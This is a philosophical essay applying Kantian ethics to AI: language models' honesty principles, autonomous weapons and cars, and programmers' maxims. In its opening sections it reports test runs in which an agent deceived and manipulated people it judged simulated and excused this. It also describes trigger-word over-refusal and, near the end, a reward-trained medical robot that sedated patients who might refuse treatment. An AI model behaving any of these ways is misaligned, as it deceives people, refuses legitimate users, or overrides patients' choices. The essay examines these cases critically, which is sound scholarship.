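Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both include honesty among these principles. A company that writes such a principle acts on a maxim of its own, perhaps to make its model honest so that customers will trust it. The model might adopt the principle, or it might only behave as the principle requires, as Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because it is good for business.

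Smith and colleagues describe how language models can differ in the way they come to refuse a request. Developers train most models to refuse certain kinds of request. Some models may reason carefully about what the user is asking, while others have only learned to react to a trigger. A model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" conforms to a rule against helping bombers, but it also refuses a historian who uses the word, which suggests that it is not guided by avoiding harm.

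Training a model on a document doesn't guarantee that it accepts what the document says. Researchers sometimes train a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, to see whether the model comes to believe it. Smith and colleagues report that this works only some of the time, and fails especially when the claim is implausible. They add that researchers have to check for the new belief with the same methods they would use on any other model. Whether a model has accepted a principle of honesty has to be checked in the same way, because being able to recite the principle isn't enough to show that the model accepts it.

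AISI's runs provided an accidental check. The testers had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave as intended would need that instruction. The agents' conduct therefore depended on whatever principles they had picked up in training. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. In those runs, it may have held back on principle, or it may never have considered going outside the challenge.

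The other nine runs do not prove that the agent lacked a principle of honesty. Kant observes that when we violate a duty, we still will that others follow it, but allow ourselves an exception. The agent's reasoning about simulated people looks rather like this, since an agent that didn't care whether it deceived real people would not need to argue that these people weren't real. This is perhaps the best evidence that a principle of honesty had some influence on the agent.

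A model could also produce the same excuse because it had learned which justifications people accept. If the principle had influenced the model's actions, removing the excuse should have reduced attacks. The attack rate stayed flat in the October experiments, which suggests that the principle affected the model's explanations more than its actions, unless the model didn't treat the edited summary as true.

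The three models that seldom attacked when continuing from the same point in the transcript may be better candidates. A low rate of attack isn't enough, because a model may hold back through lack of skill. It would be more convincing if a model worked out the deception, judged that it would succeed, and gave it up because the maintainer was a real person. Giving up a goal for that reason would also somewhat resemble the rejection of an incentive that Kant's incorporation thesis requires. The tester could then persuade the model that the maintainer was simulated and that the rules of the challenge allowed the trick. If the model went ahead only in that case, we would have good reason to think that its refusal had depended on the maintainer being a real person.

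## Autonomous vehicles and weapons: who is wronged when the machine has no duties

It is hard to settle whether a language model acts on maxims, but most philosophers assume that self-driving cars and weapons that select their own targets have neither maxims nor duties. These machines can still kill people. If they have no duties, it is unclear whether moral limits on killing apply to them, and whether anyone has wronged the people they kill.

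### A robot on the footbridge

A deontological constraint is a moral limit on what an agent may do to people, even for the sake of a better result. Kant's ban on using someone merely as a means is one. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that robots are exempt from such constraints:

1. Deontological constraints bind only moral agents.
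2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So a robot that does whatever has the best outcome breaches no constraint.

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a large man is on a footbridge above the track. Pushing him off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley. Wright reports in Kim and Schönecker's collection that about 90 per cent of people say they would not push him, and many philosophers explain this by saying that the pusher would be using him as a means. If the argument is sound, a robot could push him without breaching any constraint.

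Few Kantians would dispute step 1, since a constraint is a kind of duty. In support of step 2, Francis and Karhu (2023) observe in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that today's autonomous systems cannot be better or worse off, are not responsible for what they do, and cannot respond to duties. The last point matters most here, because a being that cannot respond to duties can hardly have any, while one that nothing could harm might still owe something to others.

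However, it doesn't follow from step 3 that the robot should push. A falling branch breaches no constraint either, and nobody infers that it should fall on someone. The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that the best outcome decides what should happen wherever constraints don't apply. This premise has some appeal. If a landslide is going to bury either one house or five, we should hope that it buries one.

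The meaning of "should" is also unclear here. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) admit that asking what a driverless car should do may sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggest asking which movement of the car would lead to the morally better outcome, or what its programmers should have designed it to do. In the footbridge case, these questions may have different answers. One death is a better outcome than five, but the programmers are moral agents, so moral constraints apply to them even if none apply to the robot. Talbot and colleagues make a separate argument about programmers, based on how rarely such conflicts arise.

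A weaker sense of "ought" does apply to machines. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson said that a toaster ought to toast bread, meaning that a toaster that doesn't is defective. Francis and Karhu point out that in this sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever it receives a properly authorised order, even if the target is an innocent civilian. So this sense doesn't help us decide what the robot on the footbridge should do.

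A robot that maximises good outcomes needs somebody to supply a ranking of outcomes. In the Moral Machine Experiment, an online study, researchers asked millions of people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most preferred to save five people rather than one. Most also preferred to spare the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the overweight, and people of high status over people of low status. Wright thinks a car programmed with these last preferences would be an immoral machine, because it would not respect people's moral equality. Nothing in Talbot and colleagues' argument favours such a ranking. But if the car has no moral constraints, an objection to the ranking has to be about what makes an outcome good or what the designers may do.

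The philosopher Linda Eggert uses the term "Perverting Permissibility" for the possibility that an impermissible act becomes permissible when people delegate it to a machine. Whether this can happen depends on why the act is wrong. Suppose someone pushes a man to his death to benefit others. If this is wrong partly because of how the pusher relates to the man, that part of the wrong is missing when a robot pushes him. If it is wrong because he has a right not to be killed for other people's benefit, it is wrong for the same reason when a robot does it. Eggert thinks the wrong of using people lies at least partly in the agent. She suggests avoiding the problem by giving machines rules based on the rights of potential victims, such as a rule never to kill civilians.

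Eggert also argues that the rules for weapons should be stricter than the rules for soldiers. Duress and poor information can excuse a soldier who kills an innocent person, but a weapon cannot have an excuse, because nobody could blame it in the first place. Eggert seems to confuse excuses with permissions here. A soldier with an excuse has still done something impermissible, so the same rule can forbid the killing whether a soldier or a weapon does it.

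Her example of self-driving cars is more persuasive. A driver may, within limits, put her own life before the lives of strangers, but a state that regulates cars has to treat its citizens equally. The state might therefore have to forbid a car from favouring its passenger, even where the passenger could permissibly have favoured herself if she had been driving.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins also co-wrote the 2015 article, which treats the machine's lack of moral agency as a reason not to give it certain decisions at all. One of the article's two objections to autonomous weapons is that they cannot exercise moral judgment, because no computational procedure can replace it. Purves and colleagues suggest that moral judgment requires an ability such as perceiving facts as moral considerations, imagining a situation morally, or adjusting one's principles and verdicts on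 cases until they fit together. They think robots lack all of these abilities.

Purves and colleagues also object that even a weapon that reliably made the right decisions would not act for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, taking something as a reason involves a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of the act. On Mark Schroeder's account, the consideration has to strike the agent as salient when he thinks about acting. Purves and colleagues deny that AI can meet either condition.

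Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is not moved by moral reasons. They also discuss a racist soldier who kills only people he is allowed to kill, but does so out of hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about a policy of sending such soldiers to war. They conclude that there is always a reason against deploying autonomous weapons, though other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

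The weapon is more like the sociopath than the racist, because the racist acts for a bad reason and Purves and colleagues hold that the weapon acts for none. But the objection doesn't show that a killing by the weapon is impermissible. They say it can be put in terms of moral worth, since the weapon cannot act for the reasons that make an act right. For Kant, an act can lack moral worth and still be permissible, as when his shopkeeper charges fair prices out of self-interest.

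Their example of landmines raises a further doubt. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while an improved one might recognise civilians and spare them. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to the improved mine, since only that mine chooses whom to kill, though they think protecting civilians can outweigh this objection. But it is hard to see why a soldier killed by the improved mine would have a complaint that a soldier killed by the ordinary one lacks, since neither mine acted for the right reasons. The objection makes more sense as a criticism of the people who let a mine choose whom to kill.

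Purves and colleagues had in mind narrow weapons systems that could not play chess or hold a conversation. An agent built on a language model can list the moral considerations for and against a strike, so it is less obvious that no AI system can treat a consideration as relevant. But such a list is little evidence of that ability unless changing the considerations also changes what the agent does.

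The two papers are compatible, because one concerns whether to let a machine decide and the other concerns how the machine should behave once it does. An army that accepted both would hesitate to build an autonomous weapon. If it built one anyway, it would have no reason to think that constraints bound the weapon itself. Neither paper's main argument explains what complaint the weapon's victims would have.

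### When nobody has breached a duty

Eggert discusses what she calls autonomised harming, in which an algorithm and not a human being decides whether to harm someone and whom to harm. She calls the resulting problem Agency Without Duties. Suppose a self-driving car kills a cyclist after misreading an unusual shadow. The manufacturer tested the car with great care, the regulator approved it on good evidence, and the owner was using it as the law allows. Then it seems that:

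1. Someone's right is violated only if somebody breaches the corresponding duty.
2. The car has no duties.
3. No human being breached a duty.
4. So the cyclist's right not to be killed was not violated.

Eggert wants to avoid this conclusion. One response is to reject step 3 by tracing every such death to the people who designed the system or switched it on. She grants that this often works, but thinks some systems may act so independently that it fails. She considers three other responses.

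The simplest response is to accept the conclusion and say the cyclist was unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. Eggert finds this inadequate because being killed by an autonomous car, though unlike being killed by a reckless driver, is also unlike being hit by a trolley that the wind has set moving. She thinks harming someone who has a right not to be harmed should have serious moral consequences, such as an obligation to put things right.

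Compensation could address part of this worry even if nobody violated the cyclist's right. Eggert herself notes that people can owe compensation for harm they caused or benefited from, even if they are not morally responsible for it. The cyclist's family might therefore be owed money even if her death was bad luck. But the payment would not explain why she seems to have been wronged. The car also differs from the lightning because people put it on the road for their own benefit. That is a good reason to reject the comparison, but it concerns the conduct of people rather than the car.

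Thomson once defended an account of self-defence that rejects step 1, since it allows something to violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate a right, because neither can be subject to a moral constraint. Eggert thinks this unpopular feature of Thomson's account might be useful for autonomous systems. If the car violated the cyclist's right, her family would have a stronger claim to compensation than the victims of mere bad luck.

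Eggert still doubts that the account can work, because it is hard to combine with the assumption that only responsible agents are subject to moral constraints. It would probably require a new category of agent that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them. The account also has trouble distinguishing the car from the boulder. If a right can be violated without any moral agent, then a boulder that kills a hiker violates her right too. The cyclist's death again resembles a natural accident, except that such accidents now count as rights violations.

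John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Mahi Hardalupas adapted this to a "moral room", in which someone produces moral decisions by following a moral rulebook. Engineers could similarly design a car to act as though it had a duty not to hit cyclists, or even as though it were following the categorical imperative.

Eggert replies that complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, while knowing what alternatives one is giving up. She thinks a moral agent needs what she calls moral receptiveness, which is the ability to recognise the moral features of a situation and reason about how they interact in unfamiliar cases, together with a desire to get the decision right. Someone who has to let one person die to save five should find the choice difficult, but a machine following a rulebook does not. Eggert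 allows that this matters more for some decisions than others, so we may want a human to pass a criminal sentence but don't need one to sort recycling.

Receptiveness is a demanding standard for moral agency, and many competent drivers might sometimes fail it. But even under a less demanding standard, the moral room doesn't show that the car wronged the cyclist. A car that acts as though it had a duty still has none, so it breaches no duty when it fails to follow the rulebook. The rulebook may prevent many deaths, which is an excellent reason to install it, but it doesn't explain what complaint the victims have when it fails.

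### Whether intentions affect permissibility

Perhaps we can describe the victim's complaint without mentioning anything in the machine's mind. This would be easier if an agent's intentions did not determine whether an act is permissible. Thomson argues in *Self-Defense* (1991) that they do not. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would intend. We would want to know how much destroying the factory would achieve and how many children would die.

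Scanlon develops a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes whether an act is permissible from whether the agent decided well, and holds that intentions bear mainly on how the agent decided. They can still matter indirectly to permissibility, for example because they help predict what the agent will do next.

Eggert describes an autonomous weapon that destroys a factory and kills civilians nearby. She thinks we cannot properly assess the deaths without knowing why the weapon acted. If it was aiming at the factory and had calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate, they might be justified. If it malfunctioned or someone had hacked it to attack people, and it hit the factory by chance, they were not justified. On Thomson's view, we could begin with the military value of the factory, the number of civilians, and whether a less harmful attack was available.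 It then matters less that many AI systems are black boxes, at least when we are judging one strike.

Parfit's example of a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool but pays for his coffee supports Thomson and Scanlon. If buying the coffee is permissible, then regarding someone as a mere tool doesn't make an act wrong. Parfit therefore distinguishes harming someone as a means from regarding them as a mere means. The man pushed off the footbridge can complain that he had to die so that others could live, even if the pusher respected him deeply. He has the same complaint if a robot that neither respects nor despises him does the pushing.

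On this view, the part of the mere-means test that concerns the agent's attitude no longer decides whether an act is permissible, and it cannot be applied to a machine without attitudes. The part that concerns the victim's role still can be. The rescue works only if the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the death of someone on a side track does not help. Anyone who thinks this difference matters morally can describe it causally, much as Lindner and Bentzen's program does, without attributing a goal to the robot.

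Kantians have good replies to this. They can use Kleingeld's distinction between maxims and outward actions to say that the gangster's action is permissible even though his maxim is not. The case then shows only that a permissible action can have a bad maxim behind it. Also, some actions, such as the borrower's lying promise, are the kind of action they are because of the intention behind them.

Purves and colleagues go further and argue that an agent must have the right intention to act rightly, though the right intention doesn't guarantee a right act. They observe that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she carries out her official duties. That is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Scanlon can say that her intentions affect what we think of her and expect from her, not whether an arrest she makes is permissible.

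A stronger reply is that intentions shape more than a single act. One pilot might attack a factory knowing that civilians will die, while another attacks the same area to kill civilians and frighten the survivors. If the civilians move to a shelter before the attack, the first pilot still bombs the factory, but the second follows the civilians. Two autonomous weapons could differ in the same way after making identical first strikes. Ward and colleagues' test would look for this difference by checking what each weapon did once the factory's destruction was guaranteed.

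Scanlon can agree that the difference matters for prediction, so the remaining disagreement is about the first strike. Those who think intentions affect permissibility say that the pilot who wants the civilians dead also wrongs them in that strike by making their deaths his means. If they are right, a weapon with no intentions cannot commit this additional wrong, and the worry about Perverting Permissibility returns. A weapon that intends civilian deaths, in Ward and colleagues' sense, could use its victims merely as means on accounts that require only an intention and a victim who cannot refuse.

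### Holding machines to duties of right

Wright's proposal also doesn't require the machine to have maxims, because it holds machines to Kant's duties of right, the enforceable duties that concern only outward conduct. According to Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Wright adds that the proposal partly answers Tonkens's worry about restricting a machine that really is free. Other people may enforce duties of right even against free agents, so building these duties into such a machine might not violate its rights.

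In the footbridge case, Wright's proposal and Talbot and colleagues' argument lead to opposite results. Wright thinks the man's right to life includes at least a right not to be coerced to die in order to help others, and that any legitimate legal system would probably have to include this much. The duty to rescue the five is an ethical duty, and duties of right that public law has settled take priority over it. Even someone sincerely convinced that pushing the man would be best must therefore respect his right. A robot built to conform to duties of right would not push him, whatever outcomes it calculated.

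Wright's answer is different for someone *driving* a trolley whose brakes have failed, with five people on the track ahead and one on a side track. Because the driver already has a legal duty to drive safely, Wright counts staying on course as killing the five by omission, not merely letting them die. The driver then has a duty of right not to kill the five and another not to kill the one, and cannot fulfil both. About 90 per cent of people say they would turn. Wright at first calls it rational to violate as few rights as possible.

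But Wright notes that principles of justice normally forbid violating one person's rights to achieve a greater good. It isn't obvious why reducing the number of rights violations should be an exception, and the one person killed could complain of being wronged either way. Elke Elisabeth Schmidt, in the same collection, suggests that a Kantian might more sensibly give up the intuition that one may flip the switch than try desperately to fit the theory to it.

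Wright's own solution is to leave the conflict to public law. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of two contradictory duties, so neither can rightfully be enforced until a legislature or court resolves the conflict. Lawmakers and judges may decide either way, as long as the decision respects everyone's equal freedom, and different places may decide differently. American states already differ on whether an injured person who was partly at fault can recover damages. A manufacturer of self-driving cars might therefore have to install different crash rules in different countries. It could not simply install the preferences from the Moral Machine Experiment, since a rule that favoured people of high status would be hard to reconcile with equal freedom.

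This proposal keeps much of the mere-means test. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant connects the concept of right with the idea that one should not make oneself a mere means for others. The man's right not to be forced to die for other people looks like an outward version of the same idea. To apply this right, we need to know that someone or something is forcing him to serve the rescue, but not whether the robot has a maxim or what the man could agree to.

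However, much of what the test implies about deception no longer applies. Kant thinks that telling someone an untruth violates his rights if it deprives him of something that belongs to him, but not in itself, because he is free to believe it or not. The sales chatbot's false promise of free cancellation may violate customers' rights, since they lose money by relying on it. The care robot's lie to Mr. Smith about the junkyard takes nothing from him, so it probably breaches no duty of right, though on O'Neill's and Korsgaard's accounts it still wrongs him.

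Wright's standard also leaves part of Eggert's problem unsolved. Kant defines the freedom that right protects as independence from constraint by another's *choice*. A landslide that blocks a road doesn't violate anybody's right, because nobody chose it. If a robot has no power of choice, its push may fall short of what public law requires even though the robot hasn't wronged the man. Thomson's account of permissibility has a similar difficulty, because her pilot is an agent with duties, whether or not the pilot has bad intentions, and the robot isn't.

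To show that someone has wronged the man on the footbridge, we therefore need to identify a person who deployed the robot, approved it or wrote its rules. This is easier if we judge only outward conduct, because that person can violate a right through carelessness without intending anyone's death. In the cyclist's case, everybody took proper care, but public law could still make the manufacturer liable without fault, as many legal systems do for defective products. Her family would then have an enforceable right to compensation, but that right would not depend on anyone having used her as a means.

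## A medical robot and the maxims of the people who program it

If the robot on the footbridge has no duties, any complaint about what it does must be about the people who built or deployed it. An easy way to judge them is to imagine a human in the robot's place. If nobody may push the man, then nobody may program a robot to push him. Under what Francis and Karhu call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, people may program a machine to act a certain way in a situation if and only if an impartial human could permissibly act that way in the same situation. Acts count as the same if they have the same morally relevant effects, so a robot's push can count as the same act as a human's.

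Francis and Karhu think the thesis is false. They argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be impermissible for a human in its place. Their main case is a medical robot that kills one patient and saves two.

### Giving a machine a disposition

Francis and Karhu hold that a programmer who makes a car brake hard for pedestrians isn't braking herself but giving the car a disposition to brake, whether it later encounters several pedestrians or none. They therefore think judging her is closer to judging someone who acquires a disposition than to judging a driver.

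The difference matters when other people know about the disposition. Suppose a police department publicly programs its robots to respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, which would kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. Potential kidnappers know they would almost certainly die, so probably nobody takes a hostage. Francis and Karhu think the department may well be allowed to do this, although it would be wrong for a human operator to order the same attack in a real siege.

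The programmer's maxim is something like "I will publicly commit the robots to lethal force, in order to stop anyone from taking hostages", which is different from the rule she puts into the robots. She hopes the rule is never triggered, but she wills that the hostages die if it is. Whether she uses the hostages depends on what deters kidnappers. If kidnappers fear for their own lives, the hostages' deaths are a side effect of crude force, but if the point is to make hostages worthless to anyone who wants a ransom, their deaths are part of the threat.

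Francis and Karhu also discuss a device that would destroy the world if anyone launched nuclear weapons at its owner. They think programming it is almost certainly permissible if rival states are sure to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong. A Kantian could object even then, because the device works by threatening the lives of millions of people to influence their governments.

### Three patients and one drug

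The medical robot is a better test because its programming doesn't affect how anyone else behaves. Three unconscious patients, Ali (blood type A), Bianca (B) and Annabelle (AB), have the same rare disease. The disease will soon reach an A, B or AB stage, each with probability 1/3, and the stage will be the same in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two.

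The robot can then give a drug to all three patients or to none. The drug reverses the effect of the disease, so the patient who would have survived dies and the other two recover. Giving the drug therefore lowers each patient's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3.

Francis and Karhu compare four versions:

| Case | What a human does | What the human knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Directs the robot after the disease has progressed | Which patient the drug will kill | Wrong, according to common sense |
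| Two | Directs the robot after the disease has progressed | Not which stage it has reached | Permissible |
| Three | Programs the robot irreversibly before the disease progresses | Not which stage it will reach | Permissible |
| Four | As in Two, but with a separate drug for each patient | Not which stage it has reached | Permissible |

In Case Three, monitors will show the stage by the time the robot gives the drug. The robot therefore gives a drug that will kill a patient already identified as healthy, which is exactly what the human in Case One may not do. If both verdicts are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

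A defender of the thesis can appeal to the Principle of Full Information. According to this principle, if we know we would rightly prefer one option whatever the facts turned out to be, we should prefer it before we learn them. If the disease reaches the A stage, we are in Case One and should withhold the drug to avoid killing Ali. If it reaches the B or AB stage, we should withhold the drug to avoid killing Bianca or Annabelle. So we should withhold it now, leaving every patient with a 2/3 chance of dying.

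Francis and Karhu reply that the principle fits badly with other things most people believe. Many people think that preventing one death matters more than curing any number of headaches. But the vans that deliver aspirin for minor pains add to traffic, and the added traffic is bound to kill at least a few people. The principle implies that we should stop the deliveries, since we would prefer to stop them whoever the victims were. Few people accept this. The example doesn't refute the principle, because an opponent could give up the claim about headaches instead. But it does show that someone who relies on common sense about Case One can't take the principle for granted.

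Case Four gives a more direct argument. Ali's separate drug affects only him. It kills him if the disease has reached the A stage and saves him otherwise, so it cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Giving it resembles operating on an unconscious cancer patient when surgery is dangerous but the cancer is twice as likely to kill him. The Principle of Full Information doesn't apply, because the drug is better for Ali at two of the stages and worse at the third. The same reasoning covers Bianca's drug and Annabelle's, and giving all three amounts to giving the single drug in Case Two.

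A surgeon who performs ten independent operations, each with a 1/3 risk of death, has about a 98 per cent chance of losing at least one patient, but nobody thinks she should stop after the third. This counts against the objection that three permissible acts can add up to a wrong one because whoever gives all three drugs is certain to kill somebody.

### How far prior interest goes

The drug is in every patient's interest before anyone knows the stage. Some writers think this is always enough to make an act permissible. Francis and Karhu take no position on that and claim only that it provides some justification. They mention a case from Mogensen and MacAskill in which a town fits its ambulances with brakes that will not stop for a pedestrian if more patients on board would die as a result of stopping. This could lower everyone's risk of death, since anyone might one day be a patient, but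 most people would think it wrong.

Case Four suggests why the medical robot is different. The drug that may kill Ali is also his best chance of surviving. The pedestrian gains nothing from the ambulance that hits her, and the town's policy benefits her only through the chance that another ambulance might some day rush her to hospital. We can't break the policy into separate treatments that each help the person they endanger, so the argument about surgery doesn't apply. The town doesn't use her either, because she is simply in the way, so if the policy is wrong, the mere-means test doesn't explain why.

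### Whether the programmer uses the patient who dies

The programmer's maxim in Case Three might be "When a disease threatens all my patients, I will have the robot give them a drug that halves each one's risk, in order to give each the best chance of living". This maxim passes the universal law test on the practical reading, which Olson adopts, because the drug would work just as well if every hospital used it. The programmer could also will that everyone act on the maxim, since she might be a patient herself.

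The maxim "Kill a healthy patient whenever this saves two others" also fits what the robot will do. To find out whether this is the programmer's real maxim, we could ask whether she would still program the robot after learning that Ali would die. If she would, lowering each patient's risk was not her purpose, or not her whole purpose.

Suppose the disease reaches the A stage and the robot's drug kills Ali. His death does nothing to help Bianca or Annabelle. In Case Four, leaving out Ali's drug at this stage would save all three. His death is therefore a side effect, as it is in Case One, where the doctor knows his name. If using someone as a means requires intending that he contribute, the doctor in Case One does not use Ali. Giving the drug may still be wrong for another reason. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for an agent that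 follows duty-based ethics, and that constitution classes harm foreseen as a side effect as only "potentially permissible".

Lindner and Bentzen's broad reading, which counts a person as a means if the action affects them at all, gives the same verdicts as Francis and Karhu. In Case One, the goals are that Bianca and Annabelle survive. The drug affects Ali and neither goal benefits him, so the program would forbid the drug. In Case Three, the modeller can list a lower risk for each patient as a goal. All three patients then count as ends, and the program permits the drug.

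The same method gives a terrible result in an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A hundred children have paraplegia. A doctor can start an automatic process that picks ten of them by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Before the lottery, each child has a 90 per cent chance of a cure and a 10 per cent chance of dying, which Francis and Karhu assume is better for the child than certain paraplegia. If the modeller lists each child's better prospects as a goal, the program permits the experiments. Yet the doctor clearly uses the ten children, because the cure depends on experimenting on their bodies.

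Frick offers another explanation of why the experiments are wrong. He thinks that people may adopt a procedure only if they could justify every stage of it to each person at the time, including the stages that a machine carries out for them. By this test, using the medical robot is wrong too, since nobody could justify the drug to Ali once the monitors show that he is healthy. Francis and Karhu reply that people need to justify what they did in programming and deploying a machine, but that the machine's behaviour is not the kind of thing anyone can justify or fail to justify.

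Francis and Karhu support this by changing the order of events. In their version, pressing a button immediately kills ten randomly chosen children, and doctors then experiment on the bodies. None of the children objected to this use of their bodies after death, so the doctors could justify the later stage. But pressing the button seems just as wrong as starting the lottery. They conclude that what matters in both cases is that the doctor kills children in order to use their bodies. This is close to Kant's prohibition, and applying it to the doctor requires no claim about the machine's intentions.

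### Whether prior consent answers the objection

The three patients have an interest in the drug but haven't consented to it, because they are unconscious. If they had all agreed to the plan before they fell ill, the programmer's case would be stronger, because nobody would have deceived them and they would have known that one of them would die.

However, a patient can normally withdraw consent before an injection, and Case Three requires a program that nobody can change. If Ali woke up at the A stage and asked the robot to leave him out, it would give him the drug anyway. He would at least be dying from a risk he had accepted for his own sake. A person selected in a lottery for lethal experiments on adult volunteers would have to serve other people's ends after refusing to. Kleingeld's account requires the doctor to make using people this way conditional on their genuine consent, and a doctor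 who builds a machine that ignores later refusals hasn't clearly done so. She could answer that people may bind themselves in advance. McDonald objects to the locked self-driving car because he thinks its buyers, who agreed to let it keep them inside, are not permitted to bind themselves to that.

Francis and Karhu make the program irreversible because a nurse could otherwise switch the robot off when the monitors showed that Ali was healthy. If the common-sense verdict on Case One is right, it seems that she ought to. The programmer could have predicted this, so programming the robot would have been pointless.

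They also suggest that fair programming might change what the nurse is permitted to do. Suppose ten people can share some resources equally and get ten units of benefit each, or unequally, so that eight get twelve and two get five. If a fair lottery decides who gets what, the unequal division gives each person an expected 10.6 units. After the lottery, it would be odd for the organisers to return to equal shares because two people lost. Perhaps the nurse may likewise leave the robot alone, even though it would have been wrong for her to give the drug by hand if nobody had programmed the robot.

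### A conflict that will probably never arise

Talbot and colleagues hold that moral constraints do not apply to robots. But they deny that this permits humans to create robots that ignore those constraints, according to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains their chapter. Their argument about programmers therefore relies on probability.

The argument starts from the thought that killing one person to cure any number of headaches is wrong, but exposing someone to a 0.01 per cent chance of death for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches may be permissible. Talbot and colleagues suggest that our reasons to provide benefits shrink in proportion to their probability, while the constraint against harm may not, so a small enough risk could be permissible. A programmer might then ignore the constraint in a situation her machine will almost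 certainly never meet.

Francis and Karhu doubt that harms and benefits differ in this way. They also point out that the argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, someone programming a single car might ignore the constraint. A company that expects to sell 100,000 cars can't, because the chance that none of them gets into such a collision is

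0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.0045 per cent.

The company should expect about ten such collisions. The formula assumes that one car's collisions are independent of another's. A shared fault could cluster the collisions, which would raise the chance of having none but leave the expected number unchanged.

The reply is weaker if a thousand small firms sell a hundred cars each. Every firm then has about a 99 per cent chance of never facing the conflict, and each could use Talbot and colleagues' argument, although their cars would together have the same ten collisions. The universal law test doesn't obviously rule this out, because each firm's chance stays the same however many others act on the same maxim.

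A simpler Kantian objection is that the probability of a situation is not part of the maxim for dealing with it. A man who has resolved to betray his friend if anyone ever offers him a million euros has a bad maxim, even if the offer is unlikely. The same seems true of a programmer who writes a rule to kill one person to spare many others headaches. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary risks such as driving to work, which slightly endangers pedestrians, because hitting one is not part of the driver's maxim.

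### When the system does something nobody intended

Francis and Karhu limit their argument to systems that act as their programmers intend. They mention one kind of exception, a weapon that its programmers built to select targets liberally, on the understanding that armies would use it only where there were no civilians. If an army uses it in a town, the army is presumably at fault.

Trained systems create a different problem, because they can do things that neither their designers nor their users intended. Suppose a hospital trains its medical robot by rewarding it for every patient who survives. In training, patients who refused treatment died more often, and the robot learned to sedate anyone who seemed likely to refuse. It later sedated a man with a broken wrist for two days. The designers' maxim was to train a robot on survival in order to save lives, and that maxim passes both of Kant's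 tests. The designers prevented the man from refusing treatment, but they didn't intend to, so they did not use him merely as a means.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) traces responsibility for such harms to the people who decided to delegate the task to the system. They are blameworthy if their purpose in delegating didn't justify taking the risk. This fits Kant's view that a maxim includes a purpose. A hospital that used the robot because it had no doctors would have a better defence than one that used it to save a little on salaries.

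Carelessness can also involve a maxim that fails the universal law test. Suppose the designers decided to skip the tests on conscious patients to sell the robot sooner. If every company did this and everyone knew it, hospitals would probably stop buying such robots, and the plan would defeat its own purpose. The universal law test therefore rules out some negligence that the mere-means test does not. It is much harder to apply if an engineer just forgot to run a test, because forgetting isn't something she did for a purpose.

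Lawyers can apply an objective standard of care to both kinds of carelessness without finding a maxim. Ayres and Balkin, who recommend such standards for AI, also propose that courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption can give the sedated man a remedy, but a Kantian can't use it as evidence of intention, because the court would make it even if the robot intended nothing.

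In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that a court should ask whether the developer, rather than the model, was negligent. In one of his examples, a user's messages to a company's chatbot suggest that she is suicidal. A week later she asks another of the company's models about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. Each model's response may have been reasonable given the information it had, but the company could perhaps have connected the two conversations.

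However, Ramakrishnan finds that the model's behaviour still matters in some cases. Suppose a negligent developer releases a model that defrauds a stranger to keep a user's business profitable. American negligence law generally gives no remedy for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship, so the victim may have no claim against the developer. The law treats the developer like a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats remarks about the market. The trader owes nothing to people who act on those remarks.

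Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a legal person performed them. To apply this duty to fraud, a court would have to decide whether the model's conduct was closely analogous to fraud or just an error. Ramakrishnan thinks that an AI system that pursues ends in service of its goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Ayres and Balkin deny that current systems have intentions as humans do. Focusing on the designers therefore doesn't entirely avoid the dispute over whether the machine has intentions.

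### Companies without a single maxim

The hospital's robot probably had many designers. One engineer chose survival as the reward, a contractor supplied the training records, a manager shortened the tests and a director approved the release. Each may have acted on an acceptable maxim without knowing that the robot would sedate anyone. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions that philosophers call such a situation a "responsibility void", where a group should answer for an outcome that no individual in it intended.

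Several firms may also be involved, with one training a general model, another adapting it for hospitals and a third running it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares tracing intent through a network of AI agents to tracing it through a corporation, and warns that the chain of responsibility may have no single endpoint. A Kantian could test each person's maxim and find nothing wrong with any of them.

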